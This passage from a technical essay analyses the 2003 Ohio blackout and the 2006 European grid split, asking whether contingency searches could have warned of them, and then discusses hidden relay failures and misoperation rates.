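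AEP's engineers then tested more severe cases, some for conditions expected in 2007. They found nine pairs of failures that, during heavy power transfers to the north, would probably cascade into voltage collapse across north-east Ohio. Some pairs combined the failure of a generator with that of part of the transmission network, and others consisted of two transmission failures. AEP presented the results to FirstEnergy on 21 May 2003. According to the meeting notes, neither company could identify a change to the network or to operating procedures that would control the flow through the South Canton transformer that summer. They agreed to pass the results to their managers and operations staff. The Task Force found no sign of these risks in any of the FirstEnergy or regional planning studies and operating protocols available to it.

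A 2000 study of multiple contingencies by ECAR, the regional reliability council, was more reassuring. It looked ahead to 2003, and none of its cases overloaded a 345-kilovolt line or broke a voltage limit at that level. FirstEnergy reported no evidence of a risk of cascading. But ECAR had compiled studies that its member companies had done on their own systems, without testing the region as a whole, so FirstEnergy was in effect relying on its own work. ECAR had not analysed the Cleveland-Akron area's voltage limits in detail for at least five years.

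FirstEnergy's study for summer 2003 concentrated on single failures. It assumed a peak load of 13,206 MW, higher than the 12,166 MW peak on 14 August, but it also assumed that all transmission equipment would be in service and that Davis-Besse would be the only large plant out. That day, three other generators, a transformer and several capacitor banks were also out. The study used a single pattern of imports and exports, and it checked only that voltages stayed between 90% and 105%. The Task Force judged the assumed conditions less stressful overall than the real ones.

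AEP's nine pairs showed that the area depended on very few plants and lines, and that two failures might be enough to bring it down, but they did not give FirstEnergy a forecast of what happened on 14 August. One of the cases AEP studied involved the loss of the Perry nuclear plant near Cleveland and the Tidd-Canton Central line. On 14 August, Perry was still running when the three lines hit trees, and Tidd-Canton Central dropped out for less than a minute, after all three had gone. AEP had modelled the loss of two elements under heavy transfers, whereas the blackout followed the loss of a generator and then three lines over more than two hours, and began as a slow series of overloads.

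### More than 800 harmless losses, then two dangerous ones

The investigators built a model of the eastern North American grid with more than 43,000 buses and 57,600 lines. They spent thousands of hours adjusting it until its voltages and flows agreed with records from more than 1,500 places at 15:05, just before Harding-Chamberlin failed. They then simulated more than 800 contingencies from that state, including the loss of Harding-Chamberlin, and none pushed a line or a voltage past its limit.

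They then repeated the test with Harding-Chamberlin out of service and found two contingencies that would push lines past their emergency limits. Losing Hanna-Juniper would overload Star-Juniper, and losing the Perry plant would overload both Hanna-Juniper and Harding-Juniper. When they put Eastlake 5 back into the model, all of these overloads disappeared. As in the three-line city, a loss that was harmless on its own had made another line critical.

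Hanna-Juniper failed 26 minutes after Harding-Chamberlin. NERC's policy allowed half an hour to respond, so FirstEnergy could have been on schedule to comply and still been too late. But an ordinary N-1 check at 15:06 would have identified Hanna-Juniper as the critical line, without a search through combinations.

The clean result at 15:05 also depended on the limits used. In a separate analysis, the investigators ran more than 10,000 power-flow simulations to find how much more load the area could carry before its voltage became unstable. Before Harding-Chamberlin failed, losing Perry would have lowered voltages at important substations to about 93%. That met FirstEnergy's 90% standard, but the area could then have taken only about 150 MW more load, or 2%, before it risked collapse. If Perry had been lost after Harding-Chamberlin, voltage at the Avon substation would have become unstable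 at 92.5%, which is above the 92% at which FirstEnergy's low-voltage alarm was set.

A screening program with FirstEnergy's limit might therefore have passed a case that was on the edge of a voltage collapse, even if its arithmetic was correct. The limit was too low to separate safe cases from dangerous ones, and searching more combinations would not have corrected it.

### A control room without alarms

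FirstEnergy had software that could have run the N-1 check. Its state estimator ran every 30 minutes, but the automatic contingency analysis had been troublesome since 1995, so engineers and operators ran it by hand when they had doubts about the grid. Nobody consulted the analysis that afternoon, either after Eastlake 5 shut down or after Harding-Chamberlin failed, an outage the operators did not know about.

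The alarm process had stalled while handling an alarm, and new data built up until it overflowed the space reserved for it. The rest of the system mostly kept working and went on sending correct data to AEP and to MISO, the Midwestern reliability coordinator that oversaw FirstEnergy. But no further alarms appeared in FirstEnergy's control room. The system had no way to signal that the alarms had failed, so the operators could not tell whether the lack of alarms meant a failure or an afternoon without problems.

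At 14:41, the main server that ran the alarm process failed. Its programs moved automatically to a backup server, as designed. A backup is good protection against a broken machine, but the alarm process was transferred in its stalled condition, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, operators' screens could take as long as 59 seconds to refresh, instead of the normal one to three seconds.

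Computer staff received automatic pages about both failures and restarted the main server by 15:08. The diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they thought they had fixed the problem. But the alarm process was still frozen, and they did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving. According to FirstEnergy, the computer staff first learned of this when an operator told them at 15:42. They then discussed a full restart of the system with the operators, who decided against it because the grid was already in trouble and a restart would have left them with even less information. FirstEnergy did the full restart early the next morning, and it cleared the fault.

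NERC thought the operators could have spotted the 15:05 loss of Harding-Chamberlin if support staff had told them that the alarm processor had failed. That is plausible, because breaker positions and flows were still coming in. But the operators would have had to look through many separate displays by hand, and their control room, unlike many others, had no wall map of the whole network.

FirstEnergy's operators did get hints by telephone. AEP called at 14:32 to ask about a brief trip of the Star-South Canton line, which had touched a tree five minutes earlier. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and saw no problem. AEP called again at 15:19 with the substation's confirmation of the trip and got much the same answer. The Perry plant reported voltage spikes at 15:36, and at 15:46 its operator warned that the plant was close to shutting down. Different FirstEnergy operators took different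 calls, kept separate handwritten logs and seldom compared what they had heard. By about 15:45 the shift supervisor had told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but FirstEnergy never declared an emergency.

### A line with no electrical effect

MISO was supposed to notice problems that a local operator missed, but its own tools were not working properly. At about 12:15, its state estimator produced a solution with too large an error because a line in Indiana was out of service but the model still showed it in service. An analyst corrected the entry and had a good contingency analysis by 13:07. While working on the problem, he had turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch.

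Staff discovered this at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but then the estimator could not reach a solution. The cause was another line, Stuart-Atlanta in southern Ohio, which had hit a tree and tripped at 14:02. Dayton Power and Light owned the line, and a different reliability coordinator, PJM, oversaw it. MISO's model did not receive the line's status automatically, and Dayton did not promptly post the outage in the database that utilities shared. At 15:09 a MISO engineer suspected Stuart-Atlanta, but an operator told him, wrongly, that it was in service. About 20 minutes later MISO called PJM and learned that the line was out. MISO's contingency analysis worked again at 15:41, the minute Star-South Canton failed for the last time. The tools were back to normal automatic operation by 16:04, two minutes before Sammis-Star tripped.

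The investigators compared power flows with the Stuart-Atlanta line in and out of service and found no noticeable difference in the load on any FirstEnergy line. A screening program that ranks outages by their effect on other lines, as most of the methods in the previous section do, would have correctly ranked this one near the bottom for its effect on power flow in the Cleveland-Akron area, and probably discarded it.

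Yet the Stuart-Atlanta outage mattered a great deal, because it kept MISO from analysing contingencies during the half hour when the analysis was most useful. The forgotten trigger explains the gap up to 14:40. The outage was the main obstacle from then until 15:41, a period that includes the loss of Harding-Chamberlin and Hanna-Juniper. The alarm failure at FirstEnergy is harder still for a grid search to catch, because the event set would normally include lines and generators but not software.

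To keep outages like Stuart-Atlanta on the list, a planner would need another test alongside the electrical one. One possibility is to run the state estimator with each line's status entered wrongly, one line at a time, and note which errors stop it from reaching a solution. That would take no more runs than an N-1 check. The test would also have to cover lines outside the coordinator's own area, since the missing data in this case came from a neighboring one.

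### Warnings that reached somebody

At about 15:33, AEP's contingency analysis showed that if Sammis-Star failed, Star-South Canton would exceed its emergency rating. AEP asked PJM to arrange 350 MW of transmission loading relief, a procedure that cuts scheduled power sales between areas to reduce the load on a line. Most requests were for 25 to 50 MW, so the operators spent time checking why this one was so large. Star-South Canton failed while they were still discussing it.

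The request would hardly have helped anyway. Relief of this kind usually needs 30 to 60 minutes to take effect, and most of the power on the overloaded lines was going to FirstEnergy's own customers. After Star-South Canton failed, cancelling every unrelated sale across the area would have reduced the load on Sammis-Star by only 59 MW, or 4%. Load shedding in Cleveland and Akron could have worked, but AEP and PJM did not ask for it.

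The companies also disagreed about how serious the overload on Sammis-Star was. At 15:56, PJM told FirstEnergy that the line seemed to be over its emergency limit, but FirstEnergy could not confirm it. PJM, MISO and AEP used an emergency rating of 1,076 megavolt-amperes for the line, while FirstEnergy used 1,310. A current at 120% of FirstEnergy's rating was therefore at about 146% of the others' rating. The investigators could not find out when or why the rating had changed, or why FirstEnergy's neighbours did not have the new one.

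MISO may have had the opposite problem of too many warnings. The Task Force reports that at around 15:00 MISO's contingency analysis showed several hundred violations, some of them in FirstEnergy's area, and that MISO discussed those with PJM. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the analysis was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04, though the software may still have been producing results from a poor estimate of the grid. There is no sign that MISO acted on the list, and several hundred violations at once would have been difficult to use even if they had been accurate.

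The investigators concluded from their modelling that FirstEnergy could have prevented the later loss of Sammis-Star by disconnecting 500 MW of load in the Cleveland-Akron area before 15:41. This might not have saved Star-South Canton, which was already touching a tree. By the time Sammis-Star was about to trip, FirstEnergy would have had to disconnect 1,500 MW, more than a fifth of the area's load. It had no automatic load-shedding scheme that could have done this, and few of the breakers that supplied customers could be opened from the control room. Its manual plan was meant for energy shortages and relied on sending people out to switch groups of customers off in turn.

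### Secure, but not well understood

The Task Force found that the grid was secure at 15:05 and concluded that no electrical condition before then had caused the blackout. But it also lists FirstEnergy's failure to properly study multiple contingencies as one of the causes. It isn't obvious why more studies would have mattered if the grid was secure at 15:05.

The Task Force uses the word "cause" in an unusual way, tying causes to organisations that had a duty to anticipate trouble and prepare for it. On that definition, poor management of reactive power counts as a cause, but a shortage of reactive power doesn't. The loss of Eastlake 5 doesn't count either, although most people would call it one cause among several, and the investigators' own simulations show that the emergency overloads after 15:05 would not have occurred with the unit running.

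Calling the grid "secure" at 15:05 meant only that it could withstand any single contingency, judged against a voltage limit that was too lax. The grid could therefore be secure and still be close to collapse. The Task Force likewise describes the system as operating at the very edge of NERC's standards.

On the evidence, FirstEnergy's missing studies mattered less than how little it did with the results it already had. AEP had done a study of the right kind and given FirstEnergy the results, but nothing changed. In 1998 FirstEnergy's own engineers had identified Perry as the most critical single loss for the Cleveland area, yet the investigators could find no plan for what operators should do if it failed. More studies might have helped if they had led to a stricter voltage limit or a load-shedding scheme.

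### Would a search have given a usable warning?

Whether a search would have found the combination depends on when it was run. In spring 2003, a planner could have put every electrical element of the trigger in the event set, since the trigger consisted of one generator and three lines. Finding the combination would not have been hard if the planner had kept to the area's main equipment. With Eastlake 5 assumed out and 30 important lines to choose from, there are only 4,060 groups of three lines, few enough to simulate every one.

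The starting state was a more serious obstacle. FirstEnergy's summer case left out most of that day's generator outages and all of its transmission outages. A planner would have had to try a range of bad but ordinary days, with several local plants out at once. The simulator would also have had to include the 138-kilovolt network, voltage and relay settings. A DC model might have shown the first overloads once the three lines were out, but not the low voltage that helped to trip the Sammis-Star line.

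It is also unclear whether the three lines form a minimal trigger set. The investigators found that restoring either Harding-Chamberlin or Hanna-Juniper would have reduced the overloads on the 138-kilovolt lines without removing all of them, so losing two lines might have been enough. The difference would hardly matter to a planner, who would have been led to the same few routes into Cleveland by any of these combinations.

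AEP's warning did not meet the last condition, that somebody can act on the result. The two companies had looked that summer for a way to control the flow through one transformer, without success. But there were other ways to protect a region that two failures could bring down, and none required knowing which lines would fail. FirstEnergy could have checked the trees under its main lines from the ground, returned to the voltage limits of the 1990s, kept its capacitors in service in August and prepared to shed load quickly.

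A search through pairs of failures would have been most useful that afternoon just after Eastlake 5 shut down at 13:31. It would probably have listed Harding-Chamberlin and Hanna-Juniper as a dangerous pair, an hour and a half before the first of them failed. By 15:06, an ordinary N-1 check would have been enough to show the danger. Either check needed a correct picture of the grid and an operator looking at it, and for most of the afternoon neither FirstEnergy nor MISO had both.

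So a search could have given a usable warning in the spring and a reason to strengthen the Cleveland-Akron area against the loss of several lines or plants. It would very likely have failed to warn of the particular sequence on 14 August, because the trees were not in any grid model and the people who needed the result did not know that their alarms had stopped.

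## Germany, 4 November 2006: a planned switching and two operators with different limits

On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a high-voltage line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass underneath. Thirty-two minutes later, the continental European grid broke into three pieces. Unlike in Ohio, no equipment had failed beforehand and no alarms had stopped working.

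### A ship, a line and a change of time

A company called a transmission system operator runs the high-voltage network in each part of the continental grid. In 2006 these companies coordinated through an association called UCTE, whose members served about 450 million people in 23 countries. The three that matter most here are E.ON Netz and RWE TSO in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands. The fullest account of the evening is UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, which a committee of member companies completed in January 2007.

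The 380-kilovolt line between Conneforde and Diele had two circuits, or separate sets of conductors. E.ON counted fourteen occasions since 1995 when the line was switched off for a ship, according to *The lessons to be learned from the large disturbance* (2007), the report by ERGEG, the European energy regulators' group.

On 18 September, the shipyard asked E.ON to switch off the line at 01:00 on 5 November. E.ON analysed the request with standard planning data, found no breach of N-1 security and provisionally agreed on 27 October. RWE and TenneT checked their grids and found them heavily loaded but secure. The companies also agreed to cut the capacity on sale for exports to the Netherlands between midnight and 06:00, by 350 MW from E.ON's area and later by another 159 MW from RWE's.

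At about noon on 3 November, the shipyard asked to have the switching three hours earlier, at 22:00 on 4 November. E.ON provisionally agreed, but the cut in exports stayed at its old time. Under the auction rules, the operators could not reduce capacity after 08:00 the day before, so the request came about four hours too late. E.ON also left the outage out of the forecast file it sent to all UCTE operators that evening. It did not tell RWE and TenneT about the new time until 19:00 on 4 November.

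It is unclear what E.ON calculated on 3 November. UCTE mentions a new analysis that found no N-1 violation, but its chapter on causes describes only an estimate from experience and adds that E.ON did not think a contingency analysis necessary. At 21:29 on the evening of 4 November, E.ON ran a load-flow calculation, which gives the flow on each line but does not test what would happen if another line failed. The calculation showed that no limit was exceeded, and the staff assumed from experience that the grid would still be N-1 secure with the line out. RWE did run an N-1 analysis at 21:30, and its own grid passed.

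### Thirty-two minutes

E.ON switched off the two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39. Power moved to other east-west lines further south, as E.ON had expected. The line between E.ON's Landesbergen substation and RWE's Wehrendorf substation took more than 600 MW of it and now carried over 1,200 MW. E.ON received warnings about two other lines, Elsen-Twistetal and Bechterdissen-Elsen. E.ON's rules allowed a line to exceed its alarm threshold by up to 25% for a short time, so the dispatchers saw no need to act at once.

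At 21:41, RWE told E.ON by telephone that its warning limit on the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line was 1,795 amperes (A). The current was then about 1,780 A, according to ERGEG. In further calls at 21:46, 21:50 and 21:52, the operators agreed that the situation was tight, but nobody reduced the flow.

Between 22:02 and 22:10, the flow rose by about 130 MW. UCTE traces about 70 MW of this to a change in the power exchange between Germany and the Netherlands, and about 30 MW to three power plants that raised their output. Generation and trading schedules often change on the hour, so a shift of this size around 22:00 was normal. UCTE's *Interim Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* had already criticised E.ON for not analysing how conditions might change in the hours after the switching.

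By 22:07 the current had passed RWE's warning limit, and at 22:08 RWE called to ask for urgent action. E.ON's dispatchers decided to join two busbars at Landesbergen. A busbar is a heavy conductor that connects the lines in a substation, and joining two of them changes how power divides among the lines. The dispatchers expected this to reduce the current on the line to Wehrendorf by about 80 A. They did not calculate the effect or consult RWE, because they thought there was no time.

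They joined the busbars at 22:10:11. The current rose instead of falling, by 67 A according to the investigators' later simulation. Two seconds later, RWE's relay at Wehrendorf disconnected the line.

The current at the trip was 2,120 A. Subtracting the simulated 67 A increase gives about 2,050 A before the busbars were joined, 50 A below the relay's setting. A load-flow calculation during the previous half hour, when the operators were already discussing the line, would have shown that this remedy would make things worse. UCTE does not count the switching as a cause of the disturbance, because the grid was already insecure, and that is fair as a judgement of where the main fault lay.

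### Two limits for one line

The two companies had set their equipment at the ends of the line differently.

| Setting | E.ON, at Landesbergen | RWE, at Wehrendorf |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1,000 A and 2,000 A | 1,795 A |
| Highest current accepted | 2,550 A, for up to an hour | 1,995 A |
| Relay disconnects the line | 3,000 A | 2,100 A |

Both companies put the line's thermal capacity at 2,000 A. A line stops carrying power when the breakers at either end open, so the lower of the two ends' relay settings applied to the whole line. By E.ON's figures, the line could carry 2,550 A for an hour, but it would trip at 2,100 A.

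E.ON said its dispatchers did not know the settings at Wehrendorf. RWE said it had supplied them in routine data exchanges, most recently in September 2003. Both statements could be true, since E.ON could have had the settings on file without its dispatchers seeing them. However, RWE also gave E.ON the settings in a telephone call that evening. ERGEG gives the figure as 1,990 A, and describes it in one place as the tripping value and in another as the highest current RWE would accept. Either way, it was far below E.ON's 2,550 A and should have prompted the dispatchers to act.

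The investigators later ran the N-1 analysis that E.ON had skipped. They took a stored snapshot of the whole grid from 21:30, removed the Conneforde-Diele line, and found that losing either Bechterdissen-Elsen or Elsen-Twistetal would push the current on Landesbergen-Wehrendorf above 2,100 A and trip that line immediately.

Neither company was set up to find this with its own data. An N-1 analysis at E.ON would have included the two Elsen outages. But with E.ON's limits in the model, any resulting current below 2,550 A on the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line would have looked like an overload that the line could carry for an hour. RWE had the correct limit but did not test outages in E.ON's grid, and no UCTE rule specified how far into a neighbour's grid an operator had to look.

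RWE tested the loss of Landesbergen-Wehrendorf, which started the cascade later that evening. It found that this outage would not cause a cascade inside its own grid or on its lines to its neighbours. The analysis did not cover the effects inside E.ON's grid, where most of the next failures occurred.

An N-1 analysis using E.ON's own data, including the wrong relay setting, would have misjudged the most dangerous line, but it might still have given the dispatchers a reason not to switch off Conneforde-Diele. UCTE found two other heavily loaded routes on which losing one circuit would have pushed the other past its alarm threshold, in some cases by more than the 25% that E.ON's rules allowed.

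### Three grids in sixteen seconds

The loss of Landesbergen-Wehrendorf overloaded a 220-kilovolt line near Bielefeld, which tripped two seconds later. Bechterdissen-Elsen followed at 22:10:19. The failures then spread south through Germany and into Austria, Hungary and Croatia. At first the relays tripped on high currents. By 22:10:28, voltages in southern Germany had fallen so far that relays there tripped on low impedance, and the generators in different parts of Europe were no longer turning in step. The grid had split in less than 16 seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene.

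| Area | Generation just before the split | Imbalance after the split | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| West, from Portugal to western Germany and Italy | 182,700 MW | about 8,940 MW short | fell to about 49 Hz |
| North-east, including eastern Germany, Poland and the Czech Republic | 62,300 MW | more than 10,000 MW too much | peaked at about 51.4 Hz |
| South-east, mainly the Balkans and Greece | 29,100 MW | about 770 MW short | fell to about 49.7 Hz |

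The south-east avoided load shedding. In the west, automatic devices disconnected customers and the pumps at pumped-storage plants, which use electricity to move water uphill. The frequency stopped falling 11 seconds after the split. The western operators shed about 17,000 MW of customers' load, nearly all of it automatically, and 1,600 MW of pumps. The European Parliament (2006) heard that five million customers lost power in France alone.

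That was about twice the original shortfall, because many small power plants had disconnected too. Large plants on the transmission grid were supposed to stay connected until the frequency fell to 47.5 Hz. Wind farms and cogeneration plants, which produce heat as well as electricity, mostly fed local networks, where looser rules usually required them to stay connected only down to 49.5 Hz. Load shedding generally started near 49 Hz, so many small plants disconnected before the devices had shed any customers.

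About 10,900 MW of generation in the west tripped during the disturbance, roughly 40% of it wind power. The only large plant on the transmission grid to trip was a 700 MW unit in Spain. The lost generation and lost imports together left a gap of nearly 20,000 MW. The generators' fastest reserves could supply only about 2,050 MW, so load shedding had to cover most of the rest.

Some countries shed far more load than others. Portugal shed 19% and the Netherlands 3%, while Switzerland had no automatic scheme yet. One reason is that the frequency stopped falling very close to the first threshold, and some measuring devices had a tolerance of up to 0.15 Hz, so some relays never operated. UCTE judged the shedding to be in line with the operators' plans, but ERGEG pointed out that Belgium should have shed 30% of its load at 49 Hz and shed only 8%. The schemes prevented a collapse but worked less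 uniformly than UCTE's summary suggests.

In the north-east, about 6,200 MW of wind power tripped because the frequency was too high, which did much to bring the frequency back down to about 50.3 Hz. Within minutes, the wind farms began to reconnect automatically, although the area still had too much power. The operators had no control over this, and many had no live data on plants connected to local networks. Polish and Czech plants had to reduce their output to compensate, so more and more power flowed east from northern Germany. By 22:35, one line in Poland was carrying 120% of its limit and one in the Czech Republic 140%. UCTE saw a real danger that the area would split again.

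After several failed attempts, operators reconnected the west and the north-east at 22:47, and the danger passed. The south-east rejoined two minutes later, and conditions returned to normal in every country in less than two hours. Most operators had lacked an overview of the whole grid, and many learned only the next day that it had split into three.

### The operators' account and the regulators'

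In the first explanations, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, E.ON blamed excessive strain on the grid in north-western Germany, and RWE blamed a surge in demand as temperatures fell to freezing, with too little generation to meet it. The records do not support RWE's explanation. The frequency stayed close to 50 Hz until the grid split, so there was no general shortage of power beforehand. Bialek (2024) also notes, in slides on the event, that it happened at night under relatively light load.

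In mid-November, E.ON presented a report that attributed the blackout to "errors of human assessment" and ruled out technical failure, according to Agence Europe's *E.ON seeks to clear itself by attributing blackout on 4 November* (2006). The dispatchers did misjudge the situation, but that only partly explains the blackout. E.ON's rules required them to check N-1 security before opening the line, but seem to have let them choose between calculation and judgement. The control centre also had no automatic contingency analysis, which most UCTE operators ran regularly. In a comparison that ERGEG published, the Austrian operator ran it every two minutes and the Italian and Polish operators every fifteen.

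UCTE named two main causes: the grid was not N-1 secure after the switching, and the operators had not coordinated well enough after the time of the switching changed. ERGEG agreed with both and named two more. It called E.ON's failure to take account of RWE's relay settings "another main cause", and it also listed the lack of control over small generators, which UCTE treated as a contributing factor.

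They disagreed more about the rules. UCTE found no fundamental deficiencies in its operating handbook, though it recommended several improvements, including a clearer definition of which parts of neighbouring grids an operator should analyse. ERGEG thought the handbook did not define N-1 security clearly enough. It also objected that the handbook bound the operators only through an agreement among themselves, and called for European rules with legal force, which came later.

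Both organisations had an interest in their conclusions. The UCTE committee's members came from the operating companies, and its chairman came from TenneT, one of the three companies most directly involved. ERGEG represented regulators who were asking for more oversight of those companies. Neither organisation audited the data that the companies supplied. But UCTE's own findings support the regulators on the definition of N-1 security. RWE ran the analysis and broke no specific rule about its scope, but still could not tell from it that an outage in a neighbouring network would trip its line.

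ERGEG also questioned how unusual the evening had been. E.ON's wind farms were producing only about half of their maximum, although UCTE had stressed the strong wind in northern Germany. ERGEG found no sudden, unforeseeable change in power flows in the data from E.ON or the other operators. If ERGEG is right, the dispatchers had even less reason to rely on experience, since a calculation based on ordinary conditions would have been fairly accurate.

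### What a routine calculation would have shown

With Conneforde-Diele out, losing one of the two Elsen lines was enough to create danger, and any normal N-1 analysis of E.ON's grid would have included that loss in its event set. In the actual incident, the flow rose gradually and then the dispatchers joined two busbars. A search that only removes lines would never include joining busbars, but it could still find the same weak line by testing the Elsen outages.

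The starting state was also available, since the investigators got their result from the 21:30 snapshot, eight minutes before E.ON opened the first circuit. A study done the day before would have been less reliable because the shared forecast omitted the outage. Planners working months ahead might have missed the case if they had looked only at times of peak demand, because the switching took place on a Saturday night with light load. Flows from east to west were large, and a substation at Borken was split in two for construction work, which blocked one of the east-west routes.

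The first lines tripped because they were carrying too much current, so a basic power-flow calculation with the correct relay settings would have been enough to give a warning. The dangerous case was also easy to find because it was a single outage.

Before 21:38, E.ON could have kept the Conneforde-Diele line in service and made the ship wait. Afterwards, it could have asked power plants to change their output. This takes at least 15 minutes, and E.ON had 29 minutes between RWE's first warning and the trip. It had done this in similar situations, once for the same shipyard. ERGEG thought E.ON could also have reconnected the line, although E.ON had cleared the ship to move at 21:42. German rules may have encouraged the dispatchers to wait, because they had to try free measures, such as switching inside substations, before measures that cost money.

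A deeper search, run weeks earlier on a grid with both Conneforde-Diele circuits in service, might have listed those two circuits and one of the Elsen lines as a dangerous group of three. E.ON would then have known in advance that switching off the line for a ship needed special care. But the search would have needed the right flows, including the effect of the work at Borken, and RWE's relay setting. With E.ON's setting, it would have made the same mistake about Landesbergen-Wehrendorf in every combination, even if it had checked millions.

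An N-1 analysis would not have shown how far the disturbance would spread. Engineers would have needed to simulate frequency with the settings of thousands of small plants to foresee the loss of 10,900 MW of generation in the west or the return of the wind farms in the north-east. The fast models in the searches described earlier leave frequency out, and the operators lacked much of the data on those plants. A more detailed study could have added most here, because it might have led to better rules for small plants that would be useful whatever started the next disturbance.

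An ordinary N-1 calculation just before the switching would have given E.ON a usable warning of the trigger, without a search for combinations of failures. To see the full danger, E.ON needed one number from RWE, the 2,100 A at which the relay at Wehrendorf would disconnect the line.

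## Hidden failures, dependent outages and what simulators omit

In both Ohio and Germany, relays disconnected lines that had nothing wrong with them. The relay on Sammis-Star responded to a heavy load at low voltage as if it were a short circuit, and the relay at Wehrendorf tripped at a limit that E.ON's dispatchers had not taken into account. A typical search would have missed both details because it removes some lines, lets others fail when they overload, and applies the same tripping rule to every line.

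### A defect that waits for a fault

Engineers began to study such relays systematically in the 1990s. Tamronglak (1994) reviewed NERC's annual disturbance reports in *Analysis of power system disturbances due to relay hidden failures* and found that the most troublesome relay failures were those that could stay hidden until abnormal conditions exposed them. He defined a hidden failure as a permanent defect that makes a relay wrongly disconnect part of the grid as a direct consequence of another switching event.

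Elizondo de la Garza (2000), in *Hidden Failures in Protection Systems and its Impact on Power System Wide-area Disturbances*, uses the wiring of a distance relay to show why only some defects stay hidden. Zone 1 has a single contact, which closes when the relay detects a nearby fault and trips the line at once. Zone 3 has two contacts in series, one that closes when the relay detects a distant fault and one that closes when a timer runs out, so the line trips only if both are closed. If the zone 1 contact sticks closed, the line trips immediately and somebody repairs the relay. A timer contact that sticks closed has no effect, perhaps for years, until a fault on a line further away closes the other contact. The relay then trips its own healthy line without giving the nearer relay time to clear the fault.

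A relay's region of vulnerability is the area in which a fault would expose the defect. For the stuck timer, that area is everything zone 3 can reach. Tamronglak proposed ranking relays by how unstable the grid would become after the failures that could occur in each region. Phadke and Thorp, in *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* (1996), suggested adding digital equipment to supervise the relays at the top of such a ranking.

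A hidden failure differs from an ordinary fault, in which the problem is on the line and the relay should trip it, as when the Hanna-Juniper line touched a tree. A hidden failure also differs from a common cause, a condition that can disable several pieces of equipment without any relay being defective, such as the overgrown trees under three Ohio lines. A relay can also do harm without a hidden failure. The one at Wehrendorf worked correctly, and its owner knew its setting.

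The relay on Sammis-Star is a borderline case of hidden failure. *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies by rational supervision*, a report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, counts unsuitable settings and wrong connections as hidden failures, along with broken components, so the relay qualifies. Tamronglak's analysis concentrated on hardware defects, and the investigators reported none in this relay. Phadke, in *Hidden failures in electric power systems*, uses a broader definition that includes any random equipment failure that causes no discernible change in the network. The definition matters for maintenance because testing a relay against its settings sheet will reveal a stuck timer but not an unsuitable setting.

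### Three quarters of major disturbances

Researchers often say that protection played a part in about 75% of major disturbances. The figure comes from a study of the significant disturbances that NERC reported from 1984 to 1988. Phadke and Thorp cite it when they say that relays were involved "in one way or another". Chen, Thorp and Dobson (2005), in *Cascading dynamics and mitigation assessment in power system disturbances*, give more than 70% and add that the relays did not necessarily start the disturbances. Their examples include the 1977 New York City blackout, in which relays failed to trip, and the 1965 north-east blackout, which began when a relay tripped on load current. Some later writers say that *hidden failures* contributed to 70 to 80% of wide-area disturbances, a stronger claim that the earlier wording doesn't support.

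Relays take part in almost every large disturbance because they are designed to disconnect equipment, and their involvement would be common even if they all worked correctly. A count of wrong trips is more informative. Bae and Thorp (1998), in *An Importance Sampling Application*, report that three of the last five major disturbances in western North America had involved false trips, though five is a very small sample. A study of blackouts can't show how often a relay malfunctions during a fault, because it leaves out all the faults that ended harmlessly.

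Misoperation statistics come closer. A misoperation occurs when protection trips but should not have, or fails to trip when it should have. ReliabilityFirst's *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities* calculates a yearly rate by dividing misoperations by all protection operations. ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in a region that includes Ohio, counted 133 misoperations in 1,843 operations in 2024, or 7.22%. The rate had been above 11% from 2016 to 2019. For western North America, WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) gives 4.55%, the lowest in five years, and its indicator report for the fourth quarter of 2025 gives 4.3%, or 53 out of 1,223. Bernhagen, in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, puts the Midwest Reliability Organization's 2024 rate at nearly 6% and expects about the same for 2025.

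These rates leave out every relay that was exposed to a nearby fault and correctly did nothing, so they are not the probability that a given relay has a hidden defect. If each fault leads to one correct operation and exposes eight other relays, each with a 1% chance of tripping wrongly, a hundred faults would produce 100 correct operations and eight false trips, a misoperation rate of 7.4%. On the same assumptions, the recent rates of 4.3% to 7.2% imply a chance of roughly 0.6% to 1% for each exposed relay. The estimate is good to an order of magnitude at best, because the assumptions are crude and the official counts also include failures to trip.

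Incorrect settings accounted for 41% of WECC's misoperations in 2024, and relay failures or malfunctions for 14%. *NERC MISOPS*, an Oak Ridge study of older reports, attributed about a quarter of misoperations to settings and another quarter to relay and communication failures. It found that unnecessary trips were by far the most common kind. Technology may be making settings harder to get right. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) describes protection and control systems as a growing web of rules, algorithms and interdependencies, in which modern relays decide within milliseconds.

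The rates count every misoperation equally, wherever it happens. ReliabilityFirst states in its *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) that it did not consider the effect of a misoperation on the grid. One false trip beside a heavily loaded corridor may matter more than fifty elsewhere. A falling rate is therefore good news, but it doesn't show that the risk of a large blackout has fallen by as much.

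### What dependence does to the odds

Two lines that are each out of service with probability 0.001, like those in the first section, are both out with probability 10⁻⁶ if the outages are independent. Now suppose that a fault on the first line exposes a defect in the second line's relay, and that the defect is present with probability 0.01. The probability of losing both becomes

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 10⁻⁵

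A fault on one line that exposes a defective relay at another is ten times as likely as two independent outages, and about twenty times as likely if a fault on either line can expose a defect at the other. The gap widens with each further line. Three independent outages have a probability of 10⁻⁹, but a fault that exposes two defective relays has a probability of 10⁻⁷, which is 100 times as high.

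Elizondo de la Garza points out that the second outage is usually electrically close to the first, because the exposed relays are nearby. One random event therefore causes several outages in the same area, often on the lines that were about to take over the lost line's power. This happens when the grid is already under stress.

If a fault exposes eight relays, each of which may or may not trip, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of response. If each relay has an independent 1% chance of a false trip, none trip in 92.3% of cases and exactly one trips in 7.5%. Two or more trip in only 0.27% of cases, or about once in 370 faults. A planner could therefore cover 99.7% of the probability by simulating only the nine patterns with at most one trip.

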